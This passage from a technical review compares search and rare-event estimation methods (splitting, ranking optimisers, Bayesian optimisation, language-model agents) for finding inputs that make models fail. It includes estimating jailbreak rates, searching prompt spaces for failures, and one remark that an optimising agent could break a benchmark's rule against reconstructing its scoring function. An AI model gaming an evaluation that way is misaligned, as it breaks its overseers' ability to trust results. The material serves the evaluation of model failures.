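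Both methods, in their usual forms, are invariant to monotone transformations of the objective, because only the ranking of each batch affects the next. Their drawback on a tight budget is that they soon discard individual results, whereas a Gaussian process can still use the result of the first query when the five-hundredth is chosen.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting steers the search towards failures and also estimates how common they are. The idea dates from 1951, and a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, sets its thresholds during the search. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this version to neural networks.

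1. Draw N inputs at random and query them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the inputs below it and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, and undo any change that takes its score below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the failure threshold t.

Step 4 also undoes some other changes, so that the inputs stay in the proportions of the original distribution.

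The failure rate is the product of the shares of inputs that survive each step. Suppose the threshold t is 0.9. A tenth of the random inputs score at least 0.4, a tenth of those score at least 0.6, a tenth of those score at least 0.75, and a tenth of those score at least 0.9. The failure rate is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If 30% of the inputs had crossed the threshold in the last step, the estimate would be 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

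With 1,000 inputs per level, each of the four shares is estimated from about 100 survivors. A thousand random draws would contain 0.1 failures on average, too few to estimate the failure probability. The inputs left at the end are also a sample of failures, with each kind appearing roughly as often as it would among failures under the chosen distribution. A monotone transformation of the scores has no effect if the evaluator also transforms t, because every other threshold depends only on the order.

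Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while ten billion random samples missed eight of the rarest. It correctly reported no failures for the other 328. In later tests on image classifiers, its estimates agreed with random sampling wherever failures were common enough for sampling to measure.

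### The cost in queries

These networks took little compute to run, and the experiments used up to 10 million queries per level, from 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 inputs. The table compares this with random sampling, which needs about 100/p queries to estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of 10% of p.

| Failure rate | Random sampling, 10% error | Splitting with these settings |
|---|---|---|
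| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 40 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 60 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 100 billion | 90 million |

Splitting needs far fewer queries than random sampling when failures are extremely rare, but with these settings it needs 40 times as many when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Webb and colleagues got similar estimates with as few as 1,000 inputs and 100 changes each. For four levels, that still takes 400,000 queries, which would cost $400 at a tenth of a cent per query and $736,000 at the $1.84 per run mentioned earlier. An evaluator who only wants to find one failure at the 1-in-10,000 rate has a 95% chance of doing so with about 30,000 random queries.

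Subset simulation, a closely related method from structural engineering, needs fewer queries because it also uses the intermediate inputs. The version above makes 1,000 changes to an input and keeps only the final result. Subset simulation counts the result of every step as a sample, so a level of N samples takes only about N queries. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, where subset simulation needs about 100,000 queries instead of 10 million. Neighbouring samples are similar, though, so each adds less information.

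*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) gives a formula for the best accuracy that splitting methods can achieve. By that formula, estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% takes at least 920 queries, which is too many for an evaluator with 500. Bousquet also warns that the repeated small changes can greatly increase the number of queries, which is why many engineers fit a surrogate instead.

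*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer queries, as few as 200, to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The study tested ten open-weight models and, for long answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method needed only the models' answers.

Two hundred queries split into two levels of 100 can give an estimate as low as 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, while the smallest non-zero estimate from 200 random queries is 1 in 200. But 200 queries are too few to measure a very small probability precisely. Even with independent samples, a share of 10% measured on 100 inputs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The estimate might still be precise enough to show that one model is much worse than another.

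Eshra and colleagues make the small changes in a low-dimensional space built from the token embeddings of a second language model. Each point in the space determines a whole prompt, and moving the point changes some of the prompt's tokens. The resulting probabilities apply to prompts drawn from this artificial space and, as the researchers point out, are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

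### Scores that lead towards failure

Splitting works only if inputs with higher scores are better starting points for finding failures. Answer length meets this condition well, since a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens is plausibly closer to one that produces 20,000 than a prompt that produces 200 is. Webb and colleagues also had a suitable score for image classifiers, which was how close the strongest wrong class came to the correct one. Computing this score requires the classifier's scores for each class, not just its final label.

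With a pass/fail grader, splitting can't start if all N inputs pass, because there is no top 10% to separate, so every input survives. The same happens when a judge gives its lowest mark to more than 90% of the inputs. The small changes can then lead anywhere in the space, which is no better than random search.

A graded score can also lead the search away from the failures. Suppose most high-scoring inputs lie in a broad region where the score peaks at 0.8, while the only failures lie in a small, separate region surrounded by low scores. If no initial draw lands in the small region, the survivors gather in the broad one, and small changes can't take them across the low scores in between. The estimate keeps shrinking until it falls below a minimum the evaluator set, and the search reports a failure rate of zero. Webb and colleagues use such a minimum because the search would otherwise never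 end on a network that can't fail. A zero is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, unless there is reason to think the score leads to all the failures.

When no suitable score is available, *SCARCE* learns one from examples. It scores each input by how close a model's internal representation of it is to those of known failures. In an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, the representations came from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. The estimated rates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method needs labelled failures, so it is more suitable for evaluators measuring how common a known type of failure is than for those who haven't found any.

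Other researchers use the internals of the model under test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) cites work by Webb and colleagues as an earlier treatment of the problem in vision, and introduces methods that don't have to find a failing input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They report that existing methods that search over the input text often find no example of the rarest outputs and so estimate their probability as zero.

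Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, where small changes are easy to make. On models with one and four layers, their method was more accurate than the best earlier method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who can only query the model can't use this approach. It also produces activations rather than prompts, so it can suggest that a failure exists without finding an input that causes it.

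## Results on standard test functions

The convergence theorems are too loose to predict which of AdaRankOpt and Bayesian optimisation would find a bad input first within a few hundred queries. The most direct evidence is a benchmark in the 2017 revision of the ranking paper, where Malherbe and Vayatis ran AdaRankOpt and five other optimisers on 15 problems. None of the problems involves a language or vision model.

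The comparison used BayesOpt, a software library from 2014, for Bayesian optimisation. Five of the 15 problems involve tuning two settings of a regression model on real datasets, such as one on car fuel consumption. The other ten are artificial functions with two to seven coordinates. Every method ran 100 times on each problem, with default settings, noiseless scores and at most 1,000 queries.

The benchmark counts the queries a method needs to reach a target score. The 90% target is 90% of the way from the function's average to its maximum. If the average is 0.2 and the maximum is 1, the 90%, 95% and 99% targets are 0.92, 0.96 and 0.992.

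The winner on each problem can be either the method that needed fewer queries on average or the method that was faster in more of the 100 runs, ignoring differences of less than about 10%.

| Target | Lower average: AdaRankOpt / BayesOpt | Faster in more runs: AdaRankOpt / BayesOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 / 6 | 8 / 7 |
| 95% | 9 / 6 | 8 / 7 |
| 99% | 5 / 9, one tie | 2 / 12, one tie |

AdaRankOpt's lead at the coarser targets is small by either count. At the 90% target, the two methods' average query counts are within two standard errors of each other on about half the problems. On the breast cancer data, for example, AdaRankOpt took 6.1 queries and BayesOpt took 6.8. BayesOpt leads at the 99% target, and its lead looks much larger in the run-by-run count.

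The two counts differ because a few very slow runs can greatly raise an average. On Linear Slope, a function of seven coordinates, BayesOpt took 319 queries on average to reach the 90% target and AdaRankOpt took 55. Yet BayesOpt was faster in 50 of the 100 runs and slower in 46. Its average and its standard deviation of 406 are consistent with about a quarter of its runs never reaching the target and the rest taking about 77 queries.

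Malherbe and Vayatis count a run that never reaches the target as 1,000 queries, which understates the average more for methods that fail more often. On Griewank, a function of four coordinates, AdaRankOpt missed the 99% target in all 100 runs, so its average of 1,000 is a lower bound. BayesOpt averaged 423, but up to 25 of its runs may have failed. If 25 did, the other 75 took about 230 queries on average. The averages also don't show what share of runs succeed within 500 queries, which would be more useful to an evaluator with that budget.

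### Simple and complex orderings

The largest differences between the two methods mostly depend on how simple a polynomial can rank the inputs.

| Problem | 90% target: AdaRankOpt | 90% target: BayesOpt | 99% target: AdaRankOpt | 99% target: BayesOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Slope | 55 | 319 | 128 | 468 |
| Styblinski | 28 | 80 | 58 | 603 |
| Holder Table | 171 | 410 | 809 | 422 |
| Griewank | 36 | 28 | 1,000 | 423 |
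| Yacht | 17 | 14 | 449 | 19 |

Linear Slope is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a linear rule ranks all inputs correctly and AdaRankOpt can start discarding candidates after eight queries. The function's formula implies that about one input in 1.1 million meets the 90% target, so random search would need about 1.1 million queries on average. AdaRankOpt took 55, and pure adaptive search would take about 15. This is the best case for ranking because the target is very rare and the ordering can be learned almost immediately.

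Styblinski has four peaks of different heights, but it is a polynomial of degree 4, so AdaRankOpt's fourth structure contains the exact ordering. BayesOpt seems to have malfunctioned on this function, so AdaRankOpt's tenfold lead at the 99% target is not strong evidence for ranking. BayesOpt averaged 80, 150 and 603 queries for the three targets, while random search with the same cap would average about 80, 160 and 570 according to the formula. A Gaussian process with sensible settings should beat random search on a smooth function of two coordinates, so the library's defaults are a likely cause.

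Griewank is a broad dome covered in ripples. Its average is about −91 and its maximum is 0, so any score within 9.1 of the maximum meets the 90% target. The ripples change the score by at most 2, so they hardly matter for that target. The 99% target requires a score within 0.91 of the maximum, so an input also has to be near the top of a ripple.

AdaRankOpt took 36 queries to reach the 90% target and 185 to reach the 95% target, and then stalled. Malherbe and Vayatis explain that it learns the overall shape first, then meets local variations and switches to more complex rules than it needs. These variations act like noise because they reverse the order of nearby inputs. With four coordinates, quadratic rules have 14 features and rules of degree 6 have 209, so at degree 6 the search can't discard anything until it has made more than 200 queries.

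AdaRankOpt has a different weakness on Holder Table, which has 36 local peaks. It reached the 90% target much sooner than BayesOpt on average, but then took about 640 more queries to reach the 99% target, while BayesOpt took only 12 more. A likely reason is that AdaRankOpt draws at random from its whole sampling area, while BayesOpt's Gaussian process can estimate where the top of a smooth peak is from a few scores on its sides.

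The same thing may have happened on Yacht, where AdaRankOpt's average rose from 23 queries at the 95% target to 449 at the 99% target, while BayesOpt's rose from 16 to 19.

Neither BayesOpt nor AdaRankOpt reached the 99% target in any run on Deb N.1, a function of five coordinates with many narrow peaks of equal height. MLSL, which starts local searches from random points, took 257 queries on average because it only has to climb one of the peaks. At the same target, MLSL needed the fewest queries on average of all six methods on eight of the 15 problems, while BayesOpt needed the fewest on two and AdaRankOpt on none.

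### Bounding the slope instead of learning a ranking

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) proposed LIPO, which has the same structure as RankOpt but assumes a limit on the function's slope. LIPO draws random candidates and queries only those that, given this limit, could score at least as high as the best input so far. If the limit is correct, LIPO is at least as likely as random search to reach any threshold. RankOpt has the same guarantee when its ranking structure is correct.

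AdaLIPO, the version for an unknown slope, estimates the slope as the steepest between any two queried inputs, rounded up slightly, and spends one query in ten on a random draw. If the queries miss the steepest part of the function, the estimate is too low and AdaLIPO may discard the maximum. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the number of queries needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

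AdaLIPO was compared with the same BayesOpt library on ten problems, under the same protocol. To reach the 90% target, AdaLIPO needed fewer evaluations on average on six problems and BayesOpt on four. At 95% each method was ahead on five, and at 99% AdaLIPO was ahead on two and BayesOpt on seven, with one tie. AdaLIPO uses the sizes of the scores, yet its results relative to BayesOpt worsen at the 99% target, as AdaRankOpt's do. This suggests that AdaRankOpt is slow to reach that target at least partly because it draws candidates at random, and not only because it ignores the sizes of the scores.

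The two benchmarks share seven problems, and their figures for BayesOpt on these are nearly identical, so a rough comparison across them is reasonable. AdaLIPO needed fewer queries than AdaRankOpt on six of the seven at the 90% target. At the 99% target, each method needed fewer queries on three problems, and they tied on Deb N.1. The table shows the average number of queries to reach the 99% target on the other six.

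| Problem | Random search | AdaRankOpt | AdaLIPO | BayesOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 747 | 42 | 33 | 14 |
| Breast Cancer | 145 | 16 | 34 | 31 |
| Concrete | 176 | 22 | 71 | 28 |
| Housing | 406 | 25 | 65 | 19 |
| Yacht | 779 | 449 | 62 | 19 |
| Holder Table | 772 | 809 | 212 | 422 |

AdaRankOpt needed 8 to 18 times fewer queries than random search on the first four problems, but did no better on Holder Table. The original ranking benchmark didn't include random search, so it couldn't show either result.

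### Coarse targets and rare failures

AdaRankOpt's results at the 90% target may matter more than those at the 99% target to an evaluator who only needs to cross a threshold. However, the 90% target can be easy to reach. On three of the five tuning problems, random search reached it in 10 to 12 queries, so roughly one input in ten met it. An evaluator doesn't need a sophisticated search method when failures are that common. On Linear Slope, inputs that meet the 90% target are extremely rare, so an evaluator can't judge from the percentage how hard the search will be.

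The 99% targets in the table above are closer to the failures an evaluator would struggle to find. Random search's average of 747 queries on Auto MPG is an underestimate because of the cap. Allowing for that, about one input in 1,600 meets the target. By the same calculation, the rate is about one in 1,900 on Yacht and Holder Table and one in 460 on Housing. BayesOpt beat AdaRankOpt on all four. AdaRankOpt needed fewer queries on average on Breast Cancer and Concrete, where the targets are more common, but also on Linear Slope, where they are much rarer. Which method does better therefore seems to depend less on how rare the target is than on how simple the ordering is.

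### ECP

*Every Call is Precious* (Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECP, a method designed for small budgets. ECP starts with a very low slope limit, 0.01 in the experiments, rather than making random draws to estimate the slope. This limit rules out almost all candidates at first, and ECP raises it after each query and whenever it has rejected too many candidates.

ECP in effect favours candidates that could match the best score with the gentlest slope. If the best score is 0.8 and another input scored 0.2, a candidate 0.3 away from that input would need a slope of 2 to reach 0.8, while one 0.6 away would need a slope of 1. ECP therefore tends to query far from its lowest-scoring inputs, and it eventually raises the slope limit enough to consider every input that could be the maximum.

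Fourati and colleagues compared methods by their best score, averaged over 100 repetitions. With 50 queries, ECP was best or joint best on 13 of 30 problems. Three Bayesian optimisers, A-GP-UCB, SMAC3 and BoTorch, were best or joint best on 10, 9 and 8. ECP beat A-GP-UCB on 15 problems, lost to it on 11 and tied with it on four. All three Bayesian optimisers beat ECP on four of the five tuning problems and tied with it on the other.

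Some of the Bayesian results look suspicious. BoTorch is a widely used modern library, but it did worse than random search on 15 of the 17 artificial functions with two coordinates. On Himmelblau, a smooth function, it ended more than twice as far from the maximum as random search did. In the ranking benchmark, the much older BayesOpt library reached the 99% target on the same function in 32 queries on average. SMAC3's standard deviation is zero on every problem, which suggests that all its repetitions used the same random seed. As with BayesOpt on Styblinski, these results may reflect the software's setup more than the performance of Bayesian optimisation itself.

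With 100 queries, ECP was best or joint best on 17 of 28 problems and CMA-ES on 8. This comparison leaves out all three Bayesian optimisers, which limits what ECP's apparently stronger result shows. The closest substitute included is NeuralUCB, which applies an upper confidence bound to a neural network's predictions. With 300 queries on six functions, CMA-ES was best or joint best on four and ECP on three. AdaLIPO returned no result at that budget because it got stuck rejecting candidates. AdaRankOpt also relies on random draws to find acceptable candidates, so it could get stuck in the same way.

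### Language-model agents as optimisers

A 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues includes a new kind of method, a language-model agent that can analyse past scores and write its own code before choosing each query. The agent in the main comparison runs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The benchmark has 24 standard test functions, where all methods start from the same 20 inputs and then make 100 further queries. It also covers practical tasks with different query budgets, such as 25 further queries for tuning machine-learning models.

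A method's score is based 70% on how quickly it improves and 30% on its final result. On most tasks, 0 stands for the best initial input and 0.6 for the final result of a standard Gaussian-process search. On the test functions, 1 stands for the true maximum.

| Method | Test functions | Model tuning | Database tuning | Chip layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
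| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 |
| Gaussian process | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 |

The agent did best on every kind of task except database tuning, where TuRBO, the trust-region method, was clearly ahead. The two Bayesian methods beat random search on all four kinds of task, which makes BoTorch's results in the ECP benchmark look even stranger.

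Part of the agent's advantage comes from the meaning of the task and setting names. When Chen and colleagues hid these names on six practical tasks, the agent's average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Neither AdaRankOpt nor a standard Gaussian process can use such information. The test functions have no meaningful names, so the agent's lead on them must have another source. One possibility is that the model's training data included these well-known functions. The benchmark's instructions prohibit reconstructing the scoring function, but this safeguard works only if the agent follows them.

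An evaluator may be able to combine an agent with a numerical method. On four tasks, an agent that began the search and then handed it over to TuRBO scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for an agent that ran the whole search and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. Handing over also saves the cost of running the agent for the rest of the search. The benchmark doesn't count this cost, which could exceed that of the queries when they are cheap.

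AdaRankOpt is missing from this benchmark and from the ones that tested AdaLIPO and ECP, so none of them compares it with a modern Bayesian optimiser. The GLOBE software library includes AdaRankOpt, so a researcher could run that comparison without writing the algorithm from scratch.

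## Why prompts and other discrete inputs break the assumptions

Most inputs in these benchmarks are lists of numbers, so a search can make small changes to them in any direction. Prompts don't allow this because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. To use RankOpt or a Gaussian process on prompts, an evaluator can represent each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and can also restrict the search to a finite pool of candidates. Both choices change what the theory guarantees.

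### Volume and distance in a set of prompts

The ranking theory's first condition is that the inputs scoring close to the maximum occupy a positive volume. Each prompt is a single point in an embedding space, so even a million prompts have zero total volume. A point drawn at random from the space therefore has zero chance of being the embedding of a listed prompt.

The evaluator could replace each random point with the nearest prompt on a list. Each prompt then stands for a whole region, so the condition holds. But unusual prompts get larger regions than prompts with many near-copies, so the embedding determines how often the search tries each prompt.

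A simpler approach is to draw directly from a pool of N prompts and count prompts instead of measuring volume. Each prompt then has a share of 1/N, so the condition holds whatever the scores are. If the true ranking rule is in the structure, RankOpt is still never worse than random search, because the proof also works with counts. The argument also holds when neither search repeats a prompt.

If all the prompts have different embeddings, a continuous function can fit any list of scores, so the set of all continuous rules contains every possible ordering. This structure therefore contains the true rule, but it can't exclude any candidate. Malherbe and Vayatis note that RankOpt is random search with this structure and pure adaptive search with the true rule alone.

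For the 12,016 inputs in the world-model experiments, random search has a 4% chance of finding the single worst one within 500 queries. If all the scores differ, pure adaptive search needs at most 1 + ln(12,016), or about 10.4, queries on average, according to a bound in *Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization*. RankOpt is guaranteed only the same 4% chance as random search.

Ties make even the ideal search slower. The same paper distinguishes a strong version of pure adaptive search, in which every query must beat the last, from a weak version that also accepts ties. RankOpt resembles the weak version, because its sampling area includes inputs that may tie with the best one. Suppose a judge grades prompts from 1 to 5. A tenth of all prompts get at least a 2, a tenth of those get at least a 3, and so on, so 1 in 10,000 gets a 5. By the paper's formula, the weak version takes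 37 queries on average to find a prompt with a 5. If the judge only grades pass or fail, with the same failure rate, the weak version takes 10,000 queries on average, the same as random search.

The second condition, which requires level sets to close in on a single maximum, is a weak constraint on a pool of prompts. If every prompt has a different score, each level set contains only one prompt, so its nearest and farthest points from the maximum are the same. The condition then holds with c = 1 and α = 0, however erratic the scores are.

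When scores tie, c can be very large. Suppose changing one word of the worst prompt produces a harmless prompt 0.05 away, and another prompt with the same low score is 1.2 away. With α = 0, c must be at least 24. The bound on RankOpt's distance from the maximum is proportional to c², so it is at least 576 times as large as with c = 1.

That bound doesn't apply to a pool. Its proof relies on the score taking every intermediate value along a straight line of inputs from the worst input to another. No such line connects two prompts, because there are no inputs between them.

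*Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations*, by Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh, requires that the number of small balls needed to cover the near-optimal inputs is not much larger than their volume would suggest. The paper's example of a violation is a set of well-spaced points, which has no volume, although estimating the score at all of them takes at least roughly as many queries as there are points. Failing prompts scattered across an embedding space form a set like this, and finding one gives little information about where the others are.

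### Linear rules in high dimensions

A linear rule ranks prompts by a weighted sum of the d numbers in their embeddings. Such rules can produce any order of up to d + 1 prompts in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on). The differences between the embeddings of successive prompts are then linearly independent, so the evaluator can solve for weights that make each prompt score 1 higher than the previous one.

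With a typical embedding of 768 numbers, RankOpt can't discard any candidate until it has made 769 queries. An evaluator with only 500 queries would be running random search while also solving a linear program for every candidate. Quadratic rules don't help because they have 296,064 features.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counts how many orders are possible beyond this point. If Q(n, d) is the number of orders that linear rules can give n points in d dimensions, then

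Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1).

For four points in a plane, this gives 12 of the 24 possible orders. Bennett's *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix* gives the same recursion for people ranked by linear functions of d factors.

The share of orders that linear rules can produce falls quickly once there are more than d + 1 points. With ten coordinates, they can produce every order of 11 prompts, but only 83% of the orders of 12, 52% of 13 and 25% of 14. So if the scores have no linear pattern, the linear rules will probably fail within a few queries of becoming useful. With 768 coordinates, they would fail after about 775 queries. AdaRankOpt then moves to quadratic rules, which can't exclude anything for almost 300,000 more queries.

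Linear rules can be a reasonable choice for text. Many embedding models give every text a vector of length 1. Cover shows that ranking points by their distance from some centre is the same as ranking them linearly with one extra feature, half the squared length. With these embeddings, that feature is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. So "the closer a prompt is to some unknown text, the worse the model does" is a linear rule, and a plausible one for a single kind of failure.

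The difficulty arises because RankOpt keeps a candidate if any surviving rule favours it, and with 768 free weights some rule always does. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel also uses weighted sums, but it treats small weights as more likely than large ones, so it can make different predictions for different candidates after only a few queries, even though it can't rule any of them out.

### Using fewer dimensions

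An evaluator can compress the embeddings, for instance by keeping only the five directions in which the pool varies most. Linear rules can then exclude candidates after six queries, and quadratic rules, which have 20 features, after 21.

But prompts that differ only in the discarded directions now look the same. The directions along which prompts vary most may reflect topic or writing style, while a failure may depend on one word. If failing and harmless prompts end up at nearly the same point, their scores look like noise, which makes AdaRankOpt switch to more complex rules.

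Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that automatically improving a system prompt involves only a few real choices: which instructions to include, how to structure them and which examples to give. This is a reason to expect that a few dimensions could be enough. Even if failures also depend on only a few dimensions, the evaluator still has to find them.

Simple features of the text are poor substitutes. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) reports rank correlations between a model's performance and features such as prompt length and the number of worked examples. On two tasks the correlations were about −0.21 to −0.24. On two others, longer prompts with more varied vocabulary did slightly better, with correlations just above 0.1. AdaRankOpt needs a rule that orders every pair correctly. If both quantities were normally distributed, ordering pairs by a feature with a correlation of 0.24 would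 be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Prompt templates suit ranking better. Suppose one slot of a template sets the format (a plain request or a story) and another sets the language (English or Welsh). Suppose also that the search has queried a plain English request, an English story and a Welsh story, and their scores rose in that order. Changing the request to a story raised the score in English. Under a linear rule, the same change must raise it in Welsh, so the plain Welsh request must score below the Welsh story. RankOpt can discard that request after three queries.

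This works because many pairs of prompts from a template differ in exactly the same way, so the prompts are not in general position. Even without this advantage, the number of features is manageable. A template with six slots and five options per slot gives 15,625 prompts but only 24 linear features, or 264 if the rule also allows for every pair of options in different slots.

The example also shows the danger. If the model fails only on plain requests in Welsh, the linear rule has just excluded the failure.

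### Isolated failures

Some prompts fail even though every similar prompt passes. Once the evaluator has queried a few of the similar prompts, a simple ranking rule will tend to rank the failing prompt low, near them. RankOpt may then never query it, and AdaRankOpt may find it only through its exploration draws.

With one query in ten used for exploration, a budget of 500 includes about 50 draws from the whole pool. If 1 prompt in 10,000 fails, the chance that these draws find a failure is

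1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ = 0.5%,

compared with 4.9% for 500 random draws.

A rule that keeps the failing prompt can help just as much. The table assumes a pool of 10,000 prompts with one failure and a sampling area that stays fixed during the search.

| Prompts in the sampling area | Chance of finding the failure in 500 queries |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4.9% |
| 10%, including the failing prompt | 37% |
| 10%, without the failing prompt | 0.5% |

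If the area were a random 10% of the pool, it would include the failing prompt 10% of the time, and the overall chance of finding that prompt would be 4.1%. To match random search, the area has to include it about 12% of the time, so the learned rule needs to be only slightly better than chance at keeping failures. But for an isolated failure, the rule will probably be worse than chance, because the prompts most like it have low scores.

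Bayesian optimisation has the same weakness, and its standard form makes no random draws that could compensate for it. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. An untried prompt has a correlation of 0.95 with a queried prompt that scored −0.3. The Gaussian process predicts a score of −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.31, which implies a chance of failure of less than one in a trillion trillion. For a prompt unrelated to any past query, the chance is 0.13%. The search will therefore try almost all other prompts before this one.

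An evaluator can add random draws to Bayesian optimisation, with the same drawback as in AdaRankOpt. If a tenth of the queries are random, the chance of finding an isolated failure at this rate is again at least about 0.5%.

### Which prompts count as similar

A Gaussian process can learn from fewer queries than there are coordinates because its kernel fixes in advance which inputs are similar. For prompts, the evaluator has to find a kernel that reflects how the model behaves.

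*BOAT* (2026), which applies Bayesian optimisation to antibody design, describes two options for sequences. One is a kernel that compares strings directly, and the other is to convert the strings to numbers first. A simple string kernel, which the tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls the spectrum kernel, counts shared fragments:

k(s, t) = Σ_u #_u(s) · #_u(t),

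where the sum runs over all fragments u of a fixed length, and #_u(s) is the number of times u occurs in s.

If the fragments are pairs of neighbouring words, "Never reveal the password to anyone" and "Always reveal the password to anyone" share four of their five pairs, so their similarity is 0.8 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The first instruction shares no pairs with "Keep this secret from everybody", so their similarity is 0. The kernel therefore treats opposite instructions as near-copies and a close paraphrase as unrelated.

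Converting text to numbers can produce very long lists. The simplest encoding in *BOAT* uses 20 numbers for each position in the sequence, one for each amino acid. The same encoding of a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need a million numbers. It would also contain no information about meaning, since any two different tokens would be equally far apart.

Embeddings from a language model capture meaning, so the paraphrase above should be close to the original. But the model under test may treat two prompts with similar meanings very differently. Zhu and colleagues embedded every system prompt from their optimisation runs, compared the accuracies of prompts at different distances, and estimated the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated.

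This distance was about four times as long for labelling terms in financial text as for writing financial formulas or operating apps. That is a large difference for a search, because covering a region of five-dimensional space with balls a quarter as wide takes about 4⁵ = 1,024 times as many balls.

Failure scores are probably less predictable than these accuracies. Zhu and colleagues averaged each prompt's accuracy over dozens or hundreds of examples, which smooths out the prompt's effect on any single example. A failure score is usually based on one input, and sometimes on only one answer.

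An evaluator can run a similar check before choosing a search method. A hundred random queries give 4,950 pairs of prompts. If close pairs differ in score as much as distant ones, a Gaussian process can't use these distances to predict scores, and the evaluator needs a different embedding or score. The check works only with graded scores, since a hundred random prompts will usually contain no rare failures.

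The search also has to find a candidate to query. In a continuous space, the software follows the gradient of the acquisition function uphill, but *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* (2026) points out that this doesn't apply directly to sequences. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and almost none are sensible prompts. The evaluator can instead compute the acquisition function for every prompt in a fixed pool, but then the search can find only failures already in the pool.

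### Searching a learned space

Some researchers train a generative model to turn points in a continuous space into text, so that Bayesian optimisation can search the space. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model to produce the text and keeps the model's weights fixed. Each point is a list of 64 numbers that changes the activations in the model's first layer, and the model then writes a text. Every point therefore produces some output, though it may not be valid. In a search for molecules, invalid outputs scored zero.

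An evaluator would need the weights of the model that writes the prompts, but could still test another model through queries alone.

For a word-guessing game, Agarwal and colleagues trained the method on 3,072 words and their definitions. The training gives each word a code that makes the model write it, and encourages codes between two words to produce related words. The search then uses a Gaussian process and a version of expected improvement to pick each code from a box that spans the training words' codes.

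In the game, the search has to find a hidden word, and each guess is scored by how similar its embedding is to the hidden word's. With 500 guesses, BOReFT found words outside its training set in 8 of 15 runs. The best of the other language-model methods succeeded in 3, and repeated sampling without feedback succeeded in none.

When the hidden word was one of the training words, the simpler method of running Bayesian optimisation over the finite list of those words found it in all 15 runs, while BOReFT found it in 6. This suggests that an evaluator whose pool probably contains a failure should search the pool directly, and use a learned space to look for failures outside it.

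The molecule experiments suggest that searching a learned space can reach scores far above those in its training data. One task was to find molecules that a classifier rated as likely to act on the protein JNK3. The training molecules scored at most 0.04. The best molecule found in five runs scored 0.94, but the best scores in the other four runs averaged 0.23. On another protein, three other language-model methods found molecules that scored 1.00, while BOReFT's best was 0.78.

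The size of the box around the training codes affected how often the search succeeded. When Agarwal and colleagues enlarged the box slightly, the search found the hidden word in 4 of the 15 runs on words outside the training set, down from 8. Each side grew by about 23% on average, but with 64 sides this multiplied the volume by 471,000. With a larger expansion, the search found no exact matches, and about 84% of its guesses repeated earlier ones. An evaluator who widens the space to catch unfamiliar failures could therefore make the search fail altogether.

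Even in the original box, 48% of the guesses repeated an earlier word. When the language model always writes its most likely output, a small change in the code often leaves the text unchanged, so the score is flat in places and jumps in others. Sampling the output at random makes the average score a continuous function of the code, but it led to fewer exact matches in the word game. An evaluator can at least store past results to avoid running the same query twice.

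Agarwal and colleagues also bound what the learned space can contain. For any text s, the best average score available in the space is at least

f(s) − L · (coverage error + interpolation error).

Here L limits how much the score can change per unit of embedding distance. The coverage error measures how far s is from blends of the training texts, and the interpolation error measures how far the model's outputs are from the blends they should match.

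For the word game, L is taken to be 1. The median coverage error was 0.59, and a measure that tends to understate the interpolation error was 0.34. Subtracting these typical errors from the hidden word's score of 1 gives a guarantee of only about 0.07, even though the best scores in the searches averaged 0.89. For prompts the bound could be useless. If a one-word change moves a prompt by 0.05 and raises its score by 0.9, L is at least 18, and the guarantee falls far below zero.

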